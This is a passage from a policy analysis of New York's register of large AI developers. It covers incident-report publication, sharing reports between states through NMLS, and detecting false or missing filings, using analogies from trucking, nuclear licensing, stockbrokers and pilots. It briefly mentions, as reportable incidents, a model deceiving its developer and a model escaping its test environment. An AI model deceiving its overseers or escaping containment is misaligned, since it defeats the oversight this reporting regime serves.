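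Redaction needs limits too, because almost any embarrassing passage can look like a security risk to the company that wrote it. When a developer redacts a document it must publish, New York requires it to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. An official can then compare the published and full versions, but the statute doesn't require anyone to do so. Checking a few randomly chosen documents each year would make the rule more effective.

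### Whether to publish incidents

Whether to publish incident reports is the hardest question, because publication may affect what companies report. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), these reports are exempt from the freedom of information law, even after DIGIT passes a copy to another government body. Similarly, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 711-C*, state officials may share reports of ordinary cyberattacks on local governments with other agencies, including federal ones, but the public can't obtain them.

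The exemption for AI companies' risk summaries appears to cite the wrong section of the law. It refers to reports under section 1421, but large developers file these summaries under section 1422, every three months unless they agree on another schedule with DIGIT. A court would probably work out what the legislature meant, but a determined requester could still dispute it. The legislature could prevent this by correcting the section number.

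Companies must report critical safety incidents, but they also decide which incidents qualify. One category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A cautious lawyer might report a borderline case if the report would stay confidential, but decide that the same case didn't qualify if the report would be published immediately. In an invented example, developers have 20 borderline incidents a year. They report 15 in confidence, but only 9 if DIGIT publishes each report immediately. Publication would let the public see nine reports instead of none, but officials would receive six fewer.

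In the United States, NASA runs a confidential system in which pilots and other aviation staff report safety problems, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a searchable database called MAUDE. Device makers have to report, as AI developers will, and hospitals and patients also send thousands of reports. A pilot's report is often the only evidence that anything happened, so discouraging people from reporting would do more harm in aviation than in medicine.

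AI developers are like device makers when an incident harms outsiders, who can report it themselves, and more like pilots when a model misbehaves inside the company and nobody else sees it. A sensible rule would therefore require a short public summary, naming the company, of any incident that injured someone outside it. The summary would appear after 90 days or once the developer has fixed the fault, whichever comes first. Internal incidents that harmed nobody could remain confidential, apart from a yearly count for each company. The 90-day limit should be set in law so that a company can't delay publication by leaving the fault unrepaired.

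New York has chosen a weaker form of publicity, an annual report from DIGIT, starting in 2028, with anonymised, combined information about incidents. The statute requires DIGIT to send the report to the governor and legislative leaders, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes it as public. Anonymity will be difficult because only a handful of companies are on the list. If the report mentions one theft of model weights in a year when the press covered one theft, readers will be able to identify the company. If DIGIT removes enough detail to prevent that, readers may learn only that an incident occurred.

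### How mortgage regulators share one system

American states already share a register, the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), which handles licences for mortgage companies, money-transfer firms and some other financial businesses. State regulators launched it in 2008, and a subsidiary of their national association runs it.

Suppose a mortgage lender called Harlow wants to work in Ohio, Oregon and New York. It opens an account and fills in one company form with its names, addresses, owners, managers and past legal trouble. Its senior managers file forms about themselves. The system gives the company and each person a number that stays the same even if the company changes its name or a loan officer moves to another employer. Harlow then selects the three states, pays each one's fee and uploads any extra documents each requires.

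Each state makes its own decision from the same basic record. Ohio may approve Harlow while Oregon asks more questions and New York refuses. If Harlow later replaces its chief executive, it updates the record once, and every state where it holds a licence can see the change.

States can also post disciplinary actions. If Oregon fines Harlow, officials in Ohio can find the fine under Harlow's number, even if the company has since changed its name. A free website called NMLS Consumer Access shows the public each company's licences and many of the regulators' actions against it. Only users with a login can see confidential material, such as a manager's credit report.

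Companies enter much of the information themselves, and officials still have to notice when an answer is false. Other states can see a state's action only if that state posts it. But the permanent number removes one of the simplest ways to hide a bad history, and states kept their power to refuse a licence when they adopted it.

### Could NMLS carry AI safety reports?

Narayan proposes sending New York's confidential AI safety reports to other states through NMLS, the financial regulators' platform. This would save the time and money of building a new platform, because DIGIT's parent department already uses NMLS. New York also would not have to change its own law, because the RAISE Act lets DIGIT send reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include other states.

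The first difficulty is that the reports might not reach the right offices. NMLS connects financial regulators. California's financial regulator handles NMLS licences but has no role under SB 53, which is the responsibility of the state's emergency office and attorney general. New York would have to get new NMLS accounts for those two offices, or rely on the financial regulator to forward reports such as one about a model that had escaped its test environment.

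Confidentiality is a more serious problem. New York's exemption protects the report only from requests under New York law, and once a copy reaches another state, that state's public records law applies. California's exemption covers incident reports that developers submit under its own Act, but may not cover a copy that arrives from New York. A state with no AI law may have no suitable exemption. Federal law protects confidential material in NMLS when regulators share it, but that protection is for officials who oversee mortgages or financial services and probably wouldn't extend to an emergency office. States could promise secrecy in a written agreement, but an agreement can't override a public records statute, so the plan would need new legislation for some recipients.

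This material is also more dangerous to leak than the system's usual contents. A leaked mortgage application can ruin someone's credit, but a leaked report on a model's security weaknesses could help a foreign government steal the model. The RAISE Act requires DIGIT to limit access to reports on internal use to authorised staff who need the information. A platform designed to let officials in many states look up records would need much tighter access rules for these files.

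NMLS could more safely carry a notice that a report exists. If Northmere reported the hospital incident, DIGIT could post the company's permanent number, the date, a broad category such as "loss of control, injury" and the name of an official to call. California's emergency office would then know to ask about the incident, and DIGIT could check the state's secrecy rules before sending the full report through a more secure channel. Public records laws could cover even the notice, so DIGIT should write it assuming it will leak. New York would also need a rule requiring DIGIT to post a notice of every serious incident within a fixed number of days, since no platform can force it to.

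### A sample register entry

The entry below shows what a fuller register could include about Northmere on 1 July 2027. New York's form already collects the names, New York offices, owners and contacts. DIGIT could add links to published documents immediately, since anyone may link to a public web page. It might add the models and their compute by using its power to decide what the form requires, although a company could argue that the statute's list of fields limits that power. Publishing named incidents would be safer if the law were changed first. "Authorities" means those with a role in overseeing Northmere, and the checks are suggestions rather than current practice.

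| Field | Northmere's entry | Who supplies it | Who checks it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent number | FD-0007 | DIGIT | DIGIT | Public |
| Status | Filed 15 December 2026; renewal due by 15 December 2028 | DIGIT | DIGIT | Public |
| Names | Northmere Inc.; Northmere Labs | Northmere | DIGIT, against company records | Public |
| Offices | Austin (main office); New York City | Northmere | DIGIT | Public |
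| Owners of 5% or more | Founder, 31%; cloud company, 18%; investment fund, 6% | Northmere | DIGIT, with the owners | Names and approximate stakes public; supporting papers for authorities |
| Former owners, last five years | Venture capital firm, 9%, sold in 2025 | Northmere | DIGIT, with the former owner | Public |
| Contacts | Three named people | Northmere | DIGIT, by calling them | Authorities |
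| Models | Two on sale; one in internal use | Northmere | DIGIT, against published reports and inspections | Models on sale public; internal model for authorities |
| Training compute, largest model | 3 × 10^26 operations | Northmere | Outside auditor, from computing records | Range public; exact figure for authorities |
| Safety framework and model reports | Links and dated copies | Northmere | DIGIT | Public, with redactions described |
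| Outside evaluation | Hacking ability, tested in February 2027 | CAISI | CAISI | Date and subject public; scores for authorities; questions for CAISI only |
| Incidents | Loss of control, patient injured, reported 12 March 2027 | Northmere and the hospital | DIGIT, with the health regulator | Summary public after 90 days; full report for authorities |
| Penalties | None | DIGIT and the attorney general | The office that imposed the penalty, against its own records | Public |
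| Security | Outside check completed in May 2027 | Outside auditor | DIGIT | Date and standard public; findings for DIGIT only |

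## Finding false entries and companies that never registered

Northmere writes most of its own register entry. If it leaves out an owner, the entry will look like a complete one, and if it never files, DIGIT will have nothing to check. A company with a bad record could also close and register again under another name. New York's register is too new to show how often AI companies will try any of this. American registers of data brokers, radioactive materials, phone companies and trucking firms are older, and outsiders have tested several of them.

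### Companies that never register

Data brokers collect and sell personal information, usually about people who have never dealt with them. California, Texas, Oregon and Vermont require them to register. In April 2025 two privacy groups, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, compared the states' five registers (California has an old one and a new one). After grouping related companies together, they counted 750 brokers that had registered at least once. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*, the number of these that had not registered was 291 in California, 309 in Vermont, 475 in Oregon and 524 (70%) in Texas.

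Some of these companies had a lawful reason to be absent. A broker that sells only Texans' data doesn't have to register in California, and one that registered in Vermont in 2020 may have left the business since. The groups said they had not proved that anyone broke the law. Their method also can't find brokers that registered nowhere, which are probably the worst offenders.

Officials can at least estimate how many such companies exist. Suppose one state lists 200 brokers, another lists 150, and 100 are on both lists. The first state has found two-thirds of the second state's brokers. If it has found the same share of all brokers, there are 300 in total. Together the lists contain 250, so about 50 are on neither. The real number is likely higher, because a company that hides from one state probably hides from the other too.

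The groups sent their findings to the states' enforcement agencies. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Analysis Report of Data Broker Registration Gaps* (2025), for example, is a letter to Vermont's attorney general about the 309 brokers apparently missing from the state's registry. California had already brought a handful of cases against unregistered brokers. Its privacy agency has since acted against several more, and in November 2025 it set up a strike force to investigate the industry. California has a practical reason to hurry because its residents have been able since January 2026 to tell every registered broker to delete their data with a single request, which doesn't reach brokers that never registered.

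### Companies that register with false information

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the use of radioactive materials in some American states and lets the others, 37 by 2016, do their own licensing. GAO, the federal audit office, has twice invented companies to see whether they could get a licence. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes both tests.

In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) invented two companies whose only addresses were post office boxes. One obtained a genuine licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). GAO reported that to get it, its investigators had to leave their Washington office only to send and collect mail. The other company applied to a state authority, and GAO withdrew the application when officials said they would visit.

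The NRC then told its own staff and the states to visit every unknown applicant and to stop presuming good faith. GAO tried again in the first half of 2015, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. This time it rented empty premises for three invented companies and did nothing to make them look like workplaces. At one, officials asked for a state business licence that the company didn't have. They also couldn't confirm the work history of its radiation safety officer, which GAO had made up. At another, officials noticed that the drawings of the building were wrong and refused a licence until the company had installed secure storage.

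An official visited the third company, accepted its promises to build storage and hire staff later, and handed over the licence before leaving. This authority had used the longest application form of the three and had passed its latest performance review. Five applications are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but the longer form didn't protect this authority, because its official believed the answers.

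GAO then altered the licence and used it to get two suppliers to promise to sell the company a combined total of at least ten times the amount of material that can cause permanent injury. The rules didn't require either supplier to confirm the licence with the authority that had issued it (a primary-source check). In a later test, which the NRC learned of in 2022, GAO forged a licence instead of applying for one, and two suppliers accepted it and took payment. The NRC reminded licensees to verify licences and began changing its rules.

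The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, has dealt with bad entries on a much larger scale. Phone companies must certify in its Robocall Mitigation Database what they do to stop illegal automated calls. Many missed a February 2024 deadline to update their filings. The FCC listed more than 2,400 companies as deficient that December and removed 185 of them in August 2025, according to TLP's *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Releases Order Removing 185 Companies from RMD* (2025). Later that month the FCC (2025) removed over 1,200 more. Together, the two removals covered about 13.7% of all the certifications on file, according to TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs*.

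Removal is a severe penalty because phone companies may accept calls only from providers in the database, as *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025) explains. Other companies must stop taking a removed provider's calls within two business days. But the FCC made the first of these removals almost 18 months after the missed deadline. It was also mostly looking for missing or outdated paperwork, so a company that filed a convincing but false plan on time could have passed.

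Two of the FCC's other methods help catch entries that nobody maintains. Companies have 24 hours to answer a request to trace suspicious calls, and in November 2026 the FCC removed eight that had ignored repeated requests (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). The FCC also required companies to renew their certifications by 1 March 2026, and the database won't accept late renewals (Quirk, 2026, *FCC Robocall Mitigation Database Re-Certification Deadline Has Passed*). That makes defaulters easy to identify, but it also stops companies that missed the deadline by honest mistake from correcting it.

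### Penalised companies that return under a new name

American truckers call a banned firm that registers again as a new company a "chameleon carrier". Until 2008, a banned bus or trucking company could reapply online with its old name, address and phone number, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had no process for detecting this. In 2009 GAO identified 20 bus companies that were probably chameleon carriers. One was in a church, next door to the affiliated school where the banned company had been. Another was in a shop that had the banned company's brochures on the counter.

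After a fatal bus crash in Texas in August 2008, the agency began to vet new bus companies, and later household movers. Together these made up only 2% of new applicants in 2010. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) showed how to screen the rest. It compared each new company with every earlier one on seven details and gave each pair a score:

score = (company name × officer's name) + 2 × Social Security number + 2 × employer tax number + 2 × Dun & Bradstreet number + phone + 0.5 × address

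Each item counts as 1 if the two companies match on it and 0 if they don't. A Dun & Bradstreet number identifies a business location. The company's name and the officer's name count only if both match, because either can easily match by chance. A shared address counts for little because GAO found more than 10 million pairs of companies that shared an address, but only 201 that shared a Social Security number. A new company with the same name, officer and phone number as an old one scores 2. One with the same name and address but a different officer scores 0.5.

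GAO flagged a new company if it scored above 1.5 and the old company had a motive to disappear, such as a severe crash, a fine, an order to stop operating or a bankruptcy. To check that the matches were not all coincidences, GAO compared old companies with and without a motive. In 2009, 0.58% of those with a motive matched a new company, compared with 0.23% of those without. If innocent matches are equally common in both groups, they would account for about 470 (four in ten) of the 1,198 matches among companies with a motive. A match is therefore a good reason to question an applicant before deciding, rather than reject it automatically.

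GAO flagged 1,136 new companies in 2010, up from 759 in 2005. Of those flagged over the six years, 18% had a severe crash by the end of 2010, compared with 6% of other new companies. Part of this difference may arise because GAO didn't exclude companies that registered but never operated, and because a returning company may already have trucks and customers and so may have driven more. Even so, a threefold difference is large enough to justify checking the flagged companies first.

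FMCSA adopted much of this. It trained its auditors in 2012, and in *The Implementation of a Risk-Based Vetting Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* (2013) it reported to Congress on using GAO's approach. According to GAO, it extended vetting to all new applicants in February 2016. This closed a loophole. The agency hadn't been vetting freight applications, and 527 movers had switched to them. Officials suspected that some did so to escape vetting. A rule and a law from 2012 also gave the agency more power over companies that use common owners or family ties to hide a bad history. But Mondaq's *Chameleon Carriers* calls enforcement "essentially nonexistent".

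In May 2026 the agency opened a new registration system, Motus, which asks applicants for official identification and a face scan. The U.S. Department of Transportation promises that Motus will stop companies from cycling through registration numbers. Benesch's *FMCSA MOTUS Implementation* (2026) reports that some legitimate companies had trouble moving their accounts to Motus, which left customers unsure whether those companies were still authorised. Congress is considering the REVOKE Act, which would let the Secretary of Transportation inactivate an invalid registration immediately, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*. *Catching chameleons* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) compares it with another bill, the SAFE Act.

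Identity checks won't catch every false entry, because a real person can still lie about a real company. FreightWaves' *Inside hotshot trucking's ghost fleets* describes 32 companies that together had declared 38 trucks. Roadside inspectors had recorded 6,082 different vehicles operating under those companies' registrations, and had stopped one pickup truck 15 times under seven company numbers. The companies wrote their own register entries but had no control over the inspectors' records.

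### A procedure for AI

An AI authority should make its own list of the companies that ought to have filed, before it looks at who did. Few companies can buy or rent enough chips to train a frontier model, and cloud providers and chip sellers know who they are. Tax officials know which companies have revenues above $500 million, and procurement records show whose models public bodies buy. California's filings and the European Commission's list of powerful models provide further names. The authority can then write to every company on its list that hasn't registered and ask it to file or explain why the law doesn't cover it.

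Many of the replies will be legitimate, as with the data brokers. Quillon would answer that its revenue is too low. The tax office could confirm this with a yes or no, without handing over the company's accounts. But New York's disclosure section gives DIGIT no express power to demand records from cloud providers or tax officials, and secrecy laws may stop them from volunteering the information. The legislature could fix this by letting DIGIT ask them a few narrow questions.

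DIGIT should check the entries it receives with whoever holds the original record. An investment fund can confirm its stake in Northmere, and a cloud provider can confirm how much computing power it supplied. Suppose a developer says its largest training run used 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold, but its cloud bill shows 60,000 chips rented for 100 days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that rate on average, the chips could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in that time, more than twice the declared figure. The developer may have used the rest for smaller experiments or for serving customers. It should be able to show which, because data centres normally keep logs of each job.

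An AI company's chips are usually in a data centre away from its offices, so inspectors who visit only the offices may see little of use. Inspectors should ask staff to open the job logs and the list of models in internal use in front of them. They should also confirm some answers independently afterwards, as the officials did with the invented safety officer. If Northmere says it will appoint a security chief next month, the inspectors should record that it doesn't currently have one.

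With six companies on the register, officials can check every entry. With 600 deployers, they would need to check a sample. If 30 of the 600 entries are false and officials check 60 at random, they will find three false entries on average and have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But each false entry has a 90% chance of not being checked. Random checks work well for measuring how reliable the register is, while tips and mismatched records are better for deciding whom to investigate.

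To find a company that has come back under a new name, officials should compare owners, executives, addresses and assets. Suppose that after several penalties Northmere closes and sells its model, chip leases and research team to a new company, Eastwick, which belongs to the founder's sister. Eastwick has a new name, office, phone number and tax number, so it scores zero on GAO's formula. Officials could still link it to Northmere because it uses the same chips, employs the same researchers and sells what looks like the same model. Inspectors can compare the two sets of model weights directly, but a simple digital fingerprint of the files won't be enough, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

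Honest buyers also take over failed companies' models and staff, so a match shouldn't bar Eastwick from registering. DIGIT could link the two records and ask Eastwick who controls it. The trucking agency found it much easier to ask such questions before a company started operating, when the applicant had to supply the answers, than afterwards, when the agency had to prove the connection itself.

Employees may be the only people who can reveal a false entry about an internal model. New York's labour law generally forbids employers to punish workers for reporting what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but it may not protect a Northmere engineer who works in Texas. An AI law could protect employees and contractors wherever they work and void any confidentiality agreement that forbids them to speak to the authority. It should also let them report anonymously. This is hard when only five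 people know about a model, so the authority should look for a second source, such as the job logs, before it confronts the company.

### Where the checks become harder

These checks are easiest to run on a handful of large developers, because they are well known, their investors and suppliers keep records, and their former employees talk to journalists. A large developer missing from New York's list is more likely to be disputing the law's definitions than trying to avoid detection.

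Smaller developers are harder to find. A company could split its training runs across three cloud providers so that no single provider supplied enough computing power to reach the threshold. Only an authority that could add up the computing power bought from all three would notice. Smaller developers also don't have to register in New York, so DIGIT has no list it can use to identify those that should be sending incident reports but aren't.

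If a foreign developer has no office in New York, the state may have no tax return from it, and inspectors can't visit without its consent or another government's help. Its owners may hide behind companies registered in places that keep no public record of ownership. Officials could still get some information from American businesses that deal with the developer, such as app stores, payment companies and chip exporters. An agreement with its home government would be more useful, but only if that government can check the developer's answers itself.

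Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model and compare them with those of earlier models, so Tarnbrook would struggle to pass off someone else's model as its own. But the weights don't show how much computing power went into training. A common way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold. Training it on 50 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. An official can count the parameters in the file but has to rely on the developer for the number of tokens.

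Deployers are the hardest to find because there are so many of them, and one that runs an open model on its own computers needs no contract with the developer. Procurement records will reveal some public bodies that deploy models. To find private companies, an authority would have to rely on sector regulators, random checks and complaints. This is another reason to register only deployers that run frontier models on a large scale, because their data centre bills would be harder to hide.

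### What not filing costs in New York

DIGIT fines a large developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file, which comes to $365,000 over a year. The duty applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a full year's fine is less than 0.073% of a company's revenue. Northmere, with annual revenue of $8 billion, would take in enough revenue to cover it in 24 minutes.

Section 1428, as the New York State Senate publishes it, also lets DIGIT charge the company "an amount equal to the assessments owed", meaning its unpaid share of the scheme's costs. That could add about $1.7 million if six companies shared the costs equally. But the section doesn't make clear whether the charge comes on top of the original debt or only recovers it, in which case it would add nothing to the punishment.

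The fine for false information could be even smaller. It applies to each day on which a company "fails to correct false information". A company that lied about its owners for a year could argue that it didn't fail to correct anything until DIGIT pointed out the lie. If it corrected the entry that same day, it might owe almost nothing. DIGIT could reasonably reply that the days should be counted from the original filing, and a court might have to decide.

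Section 1428 preserves any other liability under the Act, and those penalties may be much larger. If a company that never registered has also concealed a critical safety incident, the attorney general can sue it for penalties that may reach millions of dollars. Knowingly filing a false document with a public office can be a crime in New York. Another state law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly breaks the law. That may be the most effective threat, because section 1428 forbids an unregistered large developer to operate but lets DIGIT impose only financial penalties.

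Phone companies fear removal by the FCC because other companies must then refuse their calls. New York could apply a little of the same pressure by telling state agencies to check the register before they buy a large developer's model. It could also link the fine to revenue. At 0.01% of annual revenue a day, a company at the threshold would pay $50,000 for each day it failed to file, and Northmere would pay $800,000.

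## Checking a developer's track record

To know how Northmere behaves, officials need its track record as well as a confirmed register entry. A track record is the documented history of a company's incidents, penalties, audit findings, and kept and broken promises. New York can't refuse to register a company because its record is bad. But the record could help DIGIT decide whose filings to read most carefully, and the attorney general could use it when asking a court for a penalty, as could a public hospital when choosing a supplier. American doctors, stockbrokers and pilots have had registers of past conduct for years, and researchers and accident investigators have examined how well these work.

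### What a record contains and how to check it

Suppose a Northmere engineer tells a newspaper that the company skipped a safety test before releasing a model. Someone has reported a lapse, but nobody has checked the report. If an outside auditor reads the test logs and sees that the test never took place, the auditor has found the lapse. If the attorney general then sues, Northmere contests the case and the judge rules against it, the attorney general has proved the lapse. An official should note which stage each item has reached, and shouldn't count one skipped test as three incidents.

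When Northmere reports its own incident, nobody else has checked the account, but companies rarely invent bad news about themselves, so an admission deserves more weight than a stranger's accusation. A settlement shows that the company paid, but not necessarily that it broke the law, because many settlements include no admission of wrongdoing. The record should also cover good conduct, such as a promised test that the company ran on time, so that officials can distinguish a careful company from one that nobody has examined.

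Officials checking Eastwick, the invented company that took over Northmere's model and researchers, should include Northmere's history in Eastwick's file, marked as Northmere's, because the same people still build the same model. They would then write to every authority that might have relevant records: California's emergency office, state attorneys general, the EU's AI Office, the Commerce Department and the health regulators. They should ask for a written answer even from authorities that find nothing, because an unanswered letter doesn't show that anyone searched.

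Each item then needs to be checked against a primary source. A news story about a fine may be correct and still omit that a higher court cancelled it a year later. Next, Eastwick should see the draft and have perhaps 20 working days to respond. Eastwick might show that an incident involved another company with a similar name, or that it has since dismissed the manager responsible.

Officials should weigh the record only after this. One simple method is to score each proven event from 1 to 10 for severity and halve the score every three years. A patient's death, scored 10, would count for 2.5 after six years, while a late filing from last month would count for 1. These numbers are arbitrary, but if the authority publishes its method in advance, its staff can't adjust the weights to favor a company. Officials should date the finished record and repeat the check regularly and after any serious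 incident.

### Doctors whose hospitals did not report them

Before 1990, an American doctor who lost the right to treat patients at one hospital could often move to another state, where nobody knew about it. Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) to stop this. According to the NPDB guidebook, hospitals must report a restriction on a doctor's right to treat patients if it was imposed because of competence or conduct and lasts more than 30 days. According to NPDB's *Hospitals*, they must also report doctors who give up their rights while under investigation, or in exchange for avoiding one. Without that rule, a hospital could let a dangerous doctor resign and say nothing. Hospitals must query the data bank when a doctor applies and every two years afterwards. The public can't look up individual doctors.

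Hospitals and other users made 3.8 million queries to the data bank in 2007, and about 14% matched a report, according to Levine and Wolfe in *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. The federal agency that runs the data bank estimated that new information from it affected about 48,000 decisions in a year.

Reporting has gone much worse. By the end of 2007, 2,845 of 5,823 hospitals (49%) had never reported restricting a doctor. Hospitals sent an average of 650 such reports a year, whereas the government had expected 5,000 and the industry 10,000. If hospitals had all been the same size and chance alone had spread the 11,221 reports among them, only about 15% would have had none. Some hospitals probably had nothing to report, since a small rural hospital may go many years without disciplining anyone, but size can't easily explain why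 48% of hospitals in Massachusetts had never reported.

Some hospitals kept suspensions below 31 days. A medical board official told Public Citizen that others changed their bylaws or had doctors take a "leave of absence". A hospital could also avoid finding anything to report. At Redding Medical Center in California, two doctors performed unnecessary heart operations on hundreds of patients between 1992 and 2002. Levine and Wolfe blame the hospital's failure to review the two doctors' work on one doctor's prestige and on the money the operations brought in.

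If a hospital persistently failed to report, the government could suspend for three years its legal protection against lawsuits over its reviews of doctors. By November 2008, the government had never done so. Hospitals must now attest every two years that they have reported everything they should. Even so, Coronis Health (2023), a medical billing company, says, citing the federal agency, that about 45% of hospitals had never reported. That figure is second-hand, but if it is right, little had changed in 16 years.

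Licensing boards did not always act on the reports that did arrive. Levine and Wolfe found almost 1,000 doctors who had at least two hospital reports, and in one case nine, but had faced no later action from any board.

Legislators writing AI laws can avoid the 30-day problem by basing the duty to report on what happened, not on how the company responded. New York does this fairly well for injuries, but it lets the company judge whether a model's deception is serious enough to report, much as a hospital can decide that a 30-day suspension is enough.

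### Brokers with a past

Anyone can look up an American stockbroker on BrokerCheck, a free website run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used its records to study about 1.2 million people registered between 2005 and 2015. They classed six of the 23 kinds of disclosure as misconduct, including criminal and regulatory offences and customer disputes that ended in the customer's favour. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct.

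Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even compared with colleagues in the same firm and place at the same time. About half of offenders lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of them were working in the industry again within a year, often at firms that already employed more people with bad records. A public register therefore didn't keep offenders out, perhaps because many customers never checked it.

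A broker's bad record is a useful warning but a poor predictor of what that broker will do next. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, found new misconduct in a given year for 2.54% of current brokers who already had a record and 0.40% of those who didn't. Brokers without a record still accounted for roughly two-thirds of the new cases, because there were so many more of them. An AI authority that inspected only developers with bad records would probably miss a lot of misconduct too.

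BrokerCheck also contains complaints that nobody has proved, so brokers can ask arbitrators to delete them. *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) identified 6,660 requests from 2007 to 2016, covering about 12% of the allegations that customers and firms had made. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits. Brokers who had won a deletion were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, which suggests that some of the deleted complaints had some basis.

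Honigsberg and Jacob also tested whether deleting allegations changed what brokers did later. FINRA drew the initial list of possible arbitrators at random, so some brokers got a more lenient list by luck. Brokers who won deletion because of a lenient list later had about 0.31 more years with allegations than those who lost. Much of the increase came from further allegations that the brokers also got deleted, so the result may partly reflect brokers who had learned to use the process, and not just brokers who treated their clients worse.

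FINRA tightened the process in October 2023. When a broker requests a deletion separately from a customer's case, the customer isn't a party, and the broker's firm may have little reason to object. FINRA's *Expungement of Customer Dispute Information* explains that three specially trained arbitrators, drawn at random, must now all agree to such a request. State regulators are notified and may attend, and brokers have two or three years to file, depending on the kind of complaint.

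A study by a group of investors' lawyers found that arbitrators granted 90% of these separate requests between January 2019 and August 2023 (reported in The DI Wire, 2023). Under the new rules, arbitrators granted 38 of 62 (61%) in 2024, 174 of 254 (69%) in 2025 and 46 of 61 (75%) in the first two months of 2026. The lawyers counted cases and FINRA counts individual complaints, so the drop from 90% to 61% may be smaller than it looks. The rise since 2024 might mean that arbitrators are relaxing again or that brokers are bringing stronger requests.

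### Brokers who moved to another register

A broker who dislikes FINRA's scrutiny can also leave its register and keep working under another regulator. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson followed 395,887 people who left between 2010 and 2020, and 133,827 of them (34%) still held a financial registration elsewhere. About 51,000 were licensed to sell insurance, which the states regulate, and 16% of that group had a record of misconduct, compared with 7% of FINRA's brokers.

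More than 90% of those who stayed in finance already held another registration when they left FINRA, so they didn't have to apply for a new licence. The researchers found only three states whose ordinary licence search showed misconduct by insurance sellers, so a customer who later looked up one of these people would usually have learned little. A search for Jonathan Smith among New York's licensed insurance sellers returned more than twenty people, with no disciplinary history for any of them.

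FINRA later tried to push out its worst brokers, with a similar result. In 2018 and 2019 it proposed rules that would make firms seek approval before hiring brokers with substantial records of misconduct, and that would restrict firms employing unusually many of them. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025), in *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*, compared the targeted brokers with similar colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and year, and found that thousands of high-risk brokers left because of the proposals, but 98% still held licences to sell insurance. FINRA had barred one man in 2008 after alleging that he sent clients false account statements. In 2022 he held five kinds of insurance licence in Florida.

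Of the former brokers working in insurance, 92% could sell annuities, retirement products that often resemble investments. The public might have benefited if reckless brokers had moved to selling car insurance instead. Brokers were more likely to move to insurance in states whose insurance regulators had smaller budgets and imposed fewer fines for their size. The evidence that they did more harm after moving is weaker. In the 2022 study, former brokers with a record who worked only in insurance had new misconduct at a rate of 2.83% a year, not much above the 2.54% for those who stayed with FINRA.

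The researchers had to match people mainly by name and state, because insurance regulators and FINRA give the same person different numbers. They recommended a single public database covering all the registers. AI authorities could avoid this matching problem with a shared permanent number for each developer, like the one mortgage regulators use.

A shared number for companies would still not track the people who work there. If Northmere's head of safety falsified a test and then joined another developer, neither company's entry would show the connection. An authority could add senior managers to the register, but it should list only misconduct that has been proved, since a false accusation can do much more damage to a person than to a company worth billions.

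### Two crashes and a late database for pilots

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain reacted wrongly to a warning that the aircraft was about to stall. Investigators learned that he had failed three government flying tests before joining Colgan and had disclosed only one. A 1996 law required airlines to ask a pilot's recent employers for their records, but not to obtain the government's record of failed tests.

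In August 2010 Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to put the pilot records held by employers and government in one electronic database. Six years later airlines still had no database to use, so Congress set a deadline of April 2017, which the FAA missed.

In February 2019 an Atlas Air cargo plane crashed in Texas, killing all three people on board. The first officer had a long history of trouble in training and had left two former employers off his application. Atlas also relied on outside agents to point out problems in the records it did receive. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded that the FAA's delay in building its pilot records database had contributed to the crash.

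The FAA issued its final rule in 2021 and gave airlines until September 2024, 14 years after Congress asked for the system, to add their older records. A pilot can still omit an employer from an application, but the employer's records now reach the next airline anyway. Fatal airline crashes are so rare that nobody can yet tell from accident figures how many the database prevents.

DIGIT and the authorities in California and Illinois could start by sharing a simple list of penalties and court decisions, all of which are already public, without waiting for a perfect system. They could add confidential reports once they have agreed on secrecy rules. A legislature that wants a larger system should set a date for the first usable version as well as for the finished one.

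### What officials can learn about AI developers in 2026

No authority keeps a comparable register of AI developers' past conduct, so in December 2026 an official would have to assemble a record from six kinds of sources.

| Source | Type of evidence | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports to states | Reported by the company | Critical safety incidents, in California since January 2026 and in New York from January 2027 | Confidential, and the company decides what qualifies |
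| Safety frameworks and their earlier versions | The company's promises | How the company plans to assess and limit severe risks | No proof that the company did what it promised |
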